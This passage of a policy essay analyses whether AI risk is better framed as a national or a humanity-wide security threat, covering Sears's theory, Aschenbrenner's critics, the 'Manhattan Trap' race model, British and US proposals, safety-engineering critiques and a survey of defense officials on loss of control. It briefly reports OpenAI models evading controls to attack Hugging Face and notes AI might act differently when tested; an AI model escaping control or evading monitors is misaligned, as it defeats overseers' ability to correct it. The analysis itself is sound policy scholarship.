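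Sears thought three conditions affect the outcome: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and aims of advocates within each country, and what political leaders believe about the threat. So a campaigner who chooses the right words may still fail if the balance of power is shifting or a president isn't interested.

### What Sears's cases show

Sears counted a case as a failure if people with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue called it an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states did too little to reduce the danger. He studied some cases briefly and three in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a researcher on existential risk, lists how he classed them. The great powers agreed to take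 extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war), but not on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

Some of these classifications are doubtful. Belfield asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention was really a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also thought Sears should have considered another success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov are more pessimistic, concluding in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. There are only about ten cases, so a few changes like these could alter the pattern.

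It is also hard to tell what caused the failures. Governments that already distrust each other are likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate, so rivalry could explain both. If so, changing the talk would help less than Sears's followers hope. Still, the cases show that great powers have sometimes limited dangerous weapons while remaining rivals, so the United States and China do not have to become friends before they cooperate on AI.

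Another difficulty is that advocates need to persuade governments early, when the evidence is weakest. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that builds on Sears's work, examines how the world came to depend on nuclear weapons. At first people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened everyone. By the time they widely recognized the danger, states had organized their defenses around the bomb and giving it up had become difficult. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, cautiously extends the argument to AI. If each new model is profitable and adds only a small risk of catastrophe, developers can always justify building one more.

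### Aschenbrenner's critics

Critics have used Sears's theory against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. They counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly meant the risk that AI poses to human survival. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal an AI system able to do AI research just before such systems began improving very rapidly. The critics concluded that he regarded China as the enemy and superintelligence mainly as the prize.

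Word counts are crude evidence, and Aschenbrenner also wrote at length about how hard it would be to control superintelligence. The stronger criticism is of his plan to gain a lead over China and then use part of it to work on safety. To get the lead, the government would have to convince itself that national survival depended on winning. It would then have to slow down just as it was about to win, on the advice of safety researchers whose warnings might be ambiguous. Officials may also keep believing that a race is close when it isn't, as Americans did when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A government might slow down anyway if one of its own models frightened it badly enough, but Aschenbrenner's plan relies on officials staying calm about the race, which his own rhetoric discourages.

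The critics also object that he presented a choice as a forecast. If enough influential people say that a government project is inevitable, officials may start one because they expect China to do the same. They add that he dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way" without examining it properly. The critics also suggested that avoiding the language of national security would delay superintelligence, because it might be so expensive that nobody would build it unless a government made it a national priority. That argument now looks weaker, since private companies have raised enormous sums and made rapid progress without a government project.

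Some people sympathetic to Aschenbrenner replied that the critics had shown only that his path was not inevitable, not that an appeal to all humanity would work. They argued that the national security establishment might be able to persuade Republican politicians who associated AI safety with left-wing causes, while the broader appeal might persuade nobody. The critics answered that the difficulty of global cooperation doesn't make a national race the next best choice, since governments can also regulate AI through ordinary politics.

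### "The Manhattan Trap"

A government that understood the danger to humanity might still race because it thought losing would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own survival. They were responding to proposals like Aschenbrenner's and to a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

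Katzke and Futerman started from two assumptions that they said supporters of a race must make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves. They did not try to prove either assumption, but argued that anyone who accepts both should expect three dangers.

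The first danger is war. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they thought that China might attack an American project before it was finished, and that the United States probably could not hide one. An attack would be unlikely if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. China might also hold back because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Good security would stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

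Loss of control is the second danger, and Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely it is in general. They pointed out that a system able to defeat any military could also defeat its owner's military. They thought such a system would have to improve extremely quickly, because rivals could copy or sabotage one that improved slowly. This speed would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman conceded that a leading state could also extend its lead gradually, but considered this less likely.

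Finally, even if the project succeeded, the few people controlling the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could use it to carry out a coup and end democracy in the United States, even though the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is greater than one in nine. Even imperfect inspections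 could give it that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. A president who was confident that American engineers could control a superintelligence, and trusted the people in charge of it, might well put the score above 10. The argument that racing is self-defeating therefore works only on leaders who already take the dangers of the race seriously.

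The assumptions also leave out the possibility of a more ordinary race, in which a government wants better AI for its economy and armed forces and its companies want to sell it. Katzke and Futerman said that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That is possible in principle, but companies building ever more capable general-purpose models may reach superintelligence without a government deciding to race for it.

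Checking compliance could be difficult for the same reason. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden activity from civilian work and can check it without learning other secrets. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet these conditions because it would need the very largest data centers. They acknowledged that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. A superintelligence project would also be hard to tell from a commercial one if the same data centers trained ordinary products.

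Other scholars have made similar arguments from self-interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warned the United States that it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it built. They saw no sign yet that China was determined to race to superintelligence, and recommended that the United States work on safety alone and with others to avoid provoking China.

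### Burnham's compact and Sanders's ban

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a prominent humanity-wide appeal on November 30, 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had briefed him on the risks. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

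Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

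Burnham described the threat as AI itself and called for nations to act together, much as Sears would have wanted. But his proposals are mild for what he called "a dangerous tipping point", with no pause and no limit on how capable AI may become. The same announcement covered a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, a bill to toughen cybersecurity rules and £500 million for work including testing frontier AI and defending public services. These national measures had money or legislation behind them, while the compact was still a proposal.

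*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a deal. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that he needs the support of the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race.

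In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for much more. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

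Although the danger is to the whole species, the phrase "national emergency" suits a senator, who can ask Congress to act but has no equivalent body to ask on behalf of humanity. Advocates in Britain have also combined the two appeals. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". To support this, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who had warned that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. ControlAI, which campaigns on the issue, helped Fairfax prepare the speech.

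### Who would act for humanity

The main objection to appealing to all of humanity is that nobody has the job of responding. A defense minister has a budget, a staff and a duty to protect one country. The G20 has no army or inspectors, and its members are free to ignore its agreements. Sears recognized this problem, which is why he thought the great powers mattered so much. But their leaders answer to their own citizens and may not put humanity first.

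One argument is that protecting humanity is also in a country's own interest, because a country can't survive if humanity doesn't. Belfield summed up Sears's view as "existential security is national security". *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) similarly argues, about nuclear weapons, that a state that ignores humanity's survival also undermines its own.

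Katzke and Futerman showed why this isn't enough. Suppose the United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control of it. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10 percent risk, which would be rational by its own standards but would endanger everyone. Someone who put humanity first might choose differently, because people can survive domination by a foreign power and might one day escape it.

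The same example suggests how a government could change its mind without becoming less selfish. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent, holding back would be safer for the United States too. An appeal to humanity might help start negotiations, but each government would also need evidence about what the other was doing.

Nuclear history gives this some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. One of them contrasts the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, while the treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. According to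 the same work, a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being while other members gave up the right to acquire them. An agreement on AI might similarly protect humanity while preserving the lead of the countries that wrote it. Sears had worried about this kind of problem, asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends" and admitting that his own work had obscured the differences between communities that fear different things.

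## The case against any security framing

Some critics, including safety engineers, legal scholars, journalists and civil liberties groups, object to presenting AI as a matter of survival, whether the nation's or humanity's. They think that talk of survival makes officials less careful about the AI they use, gives companies an excuse to avoid regulation and helps governments escape public scrutiny.

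Some of these critics reject the claim that AI threatens human survival. Others accept that people could lose control of AI, but think that defense agencies, secrecy and emergency powers are the wrong remedy. These objections are separate, so someone who finds extinction far-fetched might still want the Pentagon to test its AI properly.

### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the engineering argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that engineers solved much of this problem during the Cold War and that the AI industry is discarding the solution. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that is critical of the AI industry. Heidy Khlaaf worked on the safety of nuclear, defense and aviation systems before joining OpenAI for a time.

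The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr divided safety into two jobs. Technical experts estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The public, through its representatives and regulators, decides how much risk it will tolerate in return for the benefits. That decision sets a risk threshold, above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

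Starr also distinguished the risk to a society, such as one accident that kills thousands, from the risk to each individual. He thought democracies weigh both, while autocracies and armies care mainly about the survival of the group. Khlaaf and Myers West see this focus on the group in people who would accept harm to soldiers and civilians to stay ahead of China.

Once there is a threshold, engineers turn it into requirements for particular equipment. On one common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and one at the highest level no more than once in 10,000 times. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. To make that argument, engineers work out how each part could fail and what would happen if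 it did.

Military testing follows similar principles. Verification checks that a system meets its safety specifications, and validation checks that it does its job in the field without unacceptable risk. Both can only be done for a specific system. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of traditional safety engineering but giving them vaguer meanings. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target. Traditionally, a public decision sets the target first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. A company that does both chooses the standard it will be judged by. In other frameworks, companies promise evidence that a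 model will not undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they give no acceptable probability and don't define "catastrophe".

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, but in AI it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the safeguards. This can find problems, but it can't show that a model is reliable enough to choose targets.

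Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of existential risk and an arms race brought these looser standards into defense. If an official believes that falling behind China would be a catastrophe, an unreliable American system may look like the smaller risk. General capability tests then replace evidence that a model works for a given mission. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defense. It tested capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

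Lower military standards can have deadly consequences. In an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said Israeli forces had used language models to translate intercepted Arabic. One model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but Khlaaf said people under time pressure tend to approve whatever a machine recommends. The lower standards may also spread to civilian systems, because civilian and military engineers borrow standards from one another.

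There is little evidence that fear of extinction caused any of this. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt among the arguments for rapid adoption, but armies want faster targeting and better translation whatever they think about superintelligence. Companies also want the business. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and later made a deal with a maker of autonomous weapons, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. And Vice President JD Vance, whom Khlaaf and Myers West quote dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", was hardly influenced by AI safety advocates. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the advocates had made "safety" sound so speculative that Vance could dismiss it while praising "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove.

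Many advocates also want the strict standards that Khlaaf and Myers West want. Harris and colleagues asked for licensing and overlapping safeguards with wide margins for error, which is close to how the nuclear industry works. Advocates could add that the older methods don't cover everything. Unlike a valve, an AI system that worked against its operators might behave differently when tested, so its measured failure rate could be misleading. But that is a reason to add new tests to the old ones, and it doesn't justify using a model to help choose targets before anyone has measured how often it is wrong.

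### National security as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more concerned with how companies use the language of security than with engineering standards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every extra month of speed benefits national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should win the race first and regulate later.

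His best evidence is what companies wrote in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. They used similar language to ask for somewhat different things. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Amazon wrote that national security was "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also to become able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

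Politicians made the same argument. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to copy European regulation. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true. The first is that a lead in AI will last. He points out that on a popular chatbot ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

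The argument also depends on regulation slowing companies down enough to matter. Abiri denies this, citing a British scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision and cut the average time to approval by 40 percent. He adds that China regulates its own companies, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it.

The last assumption is that being first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it. Abiri thinks haste makes cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely in the next few years, and loss of control more likely later.

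His case on the first two assumptions is weaker than he suggests. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began improving as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. The Baidu example shows that China does regulate AI, but also that a safety review can cause a delay of half a year. It is safer to conclude that some rules are worth a delay than that good rules don't cause delays.

Abiri's article is also a poor fit for a case against everyone who calls loss of control a security threat, because he largely agrees with them. He warns that nobody might be able to recall a misaligned system once it controlled military operations, and he wants strict rules before that can happen. He accepts that AI poses national security problems but objects to deregulation as a remedy, arguing that it makes them worse. Advocates of binding limits could use most of his article.

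They could also reply that companies would talk about China whatever safety advocates did. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. That was three years before the Harris brothers began briefing officials about AI.

But advocates can make it more convincing. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned senators that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" and that a pause would hand its power to adversaries. A listener could take this as a reason for strict rules or for going faster. The Trump administration has favored speed. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) observes that officials who consider American primacy essential to security can oppose a slowdown as strategically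 dangerous.

In October 2026 Anthropic was asking for a binding law and, according to the journalist Brian Merchant in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), offering lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Merchant called the bill "a bad joke, and a remarkably self-serving one".

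The bill contains the kind of explicit threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West say AI lacks, and Congress would have to vote on it. But a company chose the numbers, and the "imminent" requirement would be hard to meet because officials could rarely show that a model was about to escape. In September, eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that the largest companies were also setting up their own standards body. Advocates of binding safeguards therefore need to consider who will write them.

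### Emergency powers and civil liberties

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde warned that officials can push opponents aside by claiming that survival is at stake. Civil libertarians fear that governments will keep the powers they gain this way and use them against people who pose no such threat.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how the government can use national security powers against an American company that asks for limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use them for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth moved to label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage, and President Trump tried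 to stop all federal agencies from using its chatbot. Anthropic sued, as First Amendment Watch reports.

In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on the use of AI by national security agencies. It requires that this use respect civil liberties and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC dismisses this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's NSM-25, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights. Small Wars Journal (2026) was more favorable to the new memorandum's language on accountability but also judged its enforcement mechanisms "thin".

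*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memo forbids unlawful domestic surveillance but doesn't settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to put the ban into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. But he warns that holding commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing the rules respect checks and balances, and he doubts that the Trump administration does.

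Advocates can fairly say that fear of losing control of AI did not cause any of this. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, and surveillance agencies would want AI anyway. Some proposals also include legal protections, such as the right of appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act. But Aschenbrenner's case for a government project relied on constitutional checks, so Horowitz's doubts directly weaken it. Those doubts are a weaker objection to a licensing system that Congress designs and courts can review.

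Moving AI into defense agencies also lets the public see less. Under Biden, a civilian standards body handled the government's voluntary testing of frontier models, but Nguyen writes that the new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies. Companies already keep much about their models secret, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military classification also hides how the armed forces use them. If a system wrongly flags someone as a suspect, that person may never learn enough to challenge the decision.

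Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, contends that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and the use of AI in war. A security framing would probably leave out discrimination too. A hiring program that rejects qualified Black applicants does not threaten the survival of the state, so a defense agency has little reason to look at it, however many people it hurts.

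This is a good reason not to let defense agencies set the whole agenda for AI. It is less clear that alarm about extinction crowds out other concerns in public debate. In September 2026, when such warnings filled the news, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the news about AI safety and regulation had opened a "really important policy opportunity", according to the institute's list of press comments. If she is right, people who want rules on discrimination might benefit from the alarm even if they think it is exaggerated.

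### Whether the danger is speculative

These objections to the remedy would be stronger if the danger were imaginary. Khlaaf told CNN in September 2026 that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance, and nobody would be alive to confirm it afterwards.

Others suspect the motives of those giving the warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suggests that the warnings double as advertising for a very powerful product. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to large AI companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction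 or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Some campaigners also have no AI product to sell, such as ControlAI, which wrote in The Spectator Australia that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement calling superintelligent AI a national and global security threat.

This is a good answer to the charge of salesmanship but not to Khlaaf's, since the researchers might sincerely believe something that nobody can test. But the argument that AI could cause extinction also depends on smaller claims that people can test, such as whether an AI system will get around its controls to complete a task. OpenAI's models did so in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, so it is no longer reasonable to call that part of the danger speculative.

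Khlaaf disputes what the incident means, saying in the Democracy Now! interview that AI "only does what we tell it to do". Khlaaf argued that OpenAI had set its models to carry out cyberattacks in an insecure environment, and that calling them "rogue" shifts the blame from the people who built them. Khlaaf is right that OpenAI was responsible. But OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face, and people can lose control of a machine that has no will of its own, whoever is at fault.

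An attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026 is weaker evidence. According to the same broadcast, an AI system continually reranked its possible plans during the attack, and investigators suspected that China was behind the attack. If they were right, the system was serving its operators, so this was a case of misuse.

According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf also told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the models reached Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's estimate of how early its usual monitors would have caught the models partly supports this. On that evidence, a law requiring such monitors during tests would have done more good than a new emergency power. More capable models might defeat the same monitors, but we can't tell from the July incident whether they would.

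## What defense officials themselves think about losing control of AI

The Pentagon's leaders think adopting AI too slowly is a greater danger than losing control of it. But when the Institute for Security and Technology anonymously surveyed 111 people with national security experience, most of them current or former officials, their median estimate was a one in three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

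### The case for moving faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the official position in the AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who ran the survey, quote its central judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth accepted that AI systems might not reliably do what their developers intend, but thought that falling behind would be worse. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", he also required every contract for AI services to allow the department "any lawful use" of the technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

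Some of the people surveyed made a similar case for speed. One wrote that "whichever military has the highest learning rate will outperform others", even if its AI is slightly worse. On this view, armed forces learn to use AI by trying it and accepting some failures, so a military that waits for a flawless system will lose to one that started earlier. Another respondent criticised "a culture that confuses caution with control". The Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes, from cloud computing to swarming drones, into equipment that troops can use. Meanwhile, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Stanford University's AI Index found the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 17 points in 2023 to about three in 2026.

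The argument that speed is worth the risk is reasonable for software that sorts intelligence reports or finds flaws in a network, since people can usually notice and correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for a system that nobody could stop, because the military would not get a chance to learn from the failure. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how badly they could go wrong.

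Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, has led the push to adopt AI. In September 2026 he responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 150 million views. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), Michael told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought these predictions fed a fear of data centers and of change in general. He said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

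Michael was explaining why the warning had spread, which doesn't tell us whether it was true. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the warning. So did Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body. Relying on the market is also a problem, because competition can stop a worried company from slowing down. Industry-wide cooperation might help more, if companies agreed on common limits.

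### What 111 practitioners said anonymously

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a survey of more than 70 questions from April 30 to July 15, 2026. It invited 350 people, offered each $150 for completing the survey, and kept their answers confidential. Of the 111 who took part, most answered online and 16 answered in an interview.

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Fewer than half of those with government experience (47 percent) had worked at the Defense Department, while 36 percent had worked at the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, with some having worked at more than one.

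| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%. The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%, but most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1% |
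| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Should AI development favor speed or safety? | 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed |

Answers clustered at the high and low ends, so few people may actually hold the median view of 33 percent. Most of the group expected AI to reach human-level ability across all domains by 2032, but they split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come first.

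Many respondents gave loss of control a substantial probability but thought a catastrophe killing 10 million people much less likely, even over a longer period, so they did not equate loss of control with mass death. They may have had different events in mind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the question was about AI that "operates outside human control", which could cover a model that escapes its test environment for a few days. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it", which would make the same estimate far more alarming.

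The press release also misreported the result, stating that 33 percent of respondents expected loss of control within ten years, when 33 percent was the median probability they gave. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A median probability of 33 percent is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that respondents were confident this would happen.

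The institute gave most prominence to its finding that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. That figure is based on only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them, fewer than half, placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, while nine placed it in the same range and 22 placed it lower.

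When respondents ranked the main threats that AI poses to American security, they put human adversaries first. Seventy-two percent placed adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is one form of losing control. This ranking is consistent with the probability estimates, because people can think an event fairly likely without thinking it the most harmful.

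Respondents worried more about control when the questions were about war. The highest-ranked risk of using AI in the armed forces was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. Sixty-two percent put this among their top three concerns, and it ranked above an adversary's AI eroding American superiority. Among the 42 people who answered optional questions about nuclear weapons, the most feared outcome was accidental use or escalation, for example after a faulty warning. Ninety-six percent of all respondents said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

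The survey's most useful finding for advocates may be that officers and officials already fear machines that act too fast for people to intervene. They have also spent their careers thinking about false alarms. Advocates would probably get a better hearing if they began their warnings about loss of control with these concerns rather than with superintelligence. But this approach might also lead officials to ban AI from nuclear command while doing little about the companies building ever more capable models.

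None of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was built and set up. Only 10 percent of all respondents wanted to prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, which the leading companies are trying to build.

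### How far to trust the survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found their respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that this probably overrepresented people who consider AI an important policy issue. Ninety-three percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85 percent dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. A defense official who rarely thinks about AI would have been unlikely to hear about the survey, and might have ignored the invitation, as about two-thirds of those invited did.

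In their foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. But a larger sample drawn from the same networks would have had the same bias.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was a partner in the project as well as a supporter. The Institute for Security and Technology states that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report includes findings that don't help the campaign, such as the low estimates of extinction risk. But a partner can still influence a survey through the choice of questions. The Future of Life Institute's head of national security work said in the press release that the results should be a "wake up call for policymakers".

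Some respondents also struggled with forecasting. Each gave an early, a middle and a late date for future advances in AI, and 17 of the 111 put the dates in an impossible order that reversing them would not fix. People who find such questions difficult may not have thought hard about the difference between a 15 percent and a 30 percent chance of losing control.

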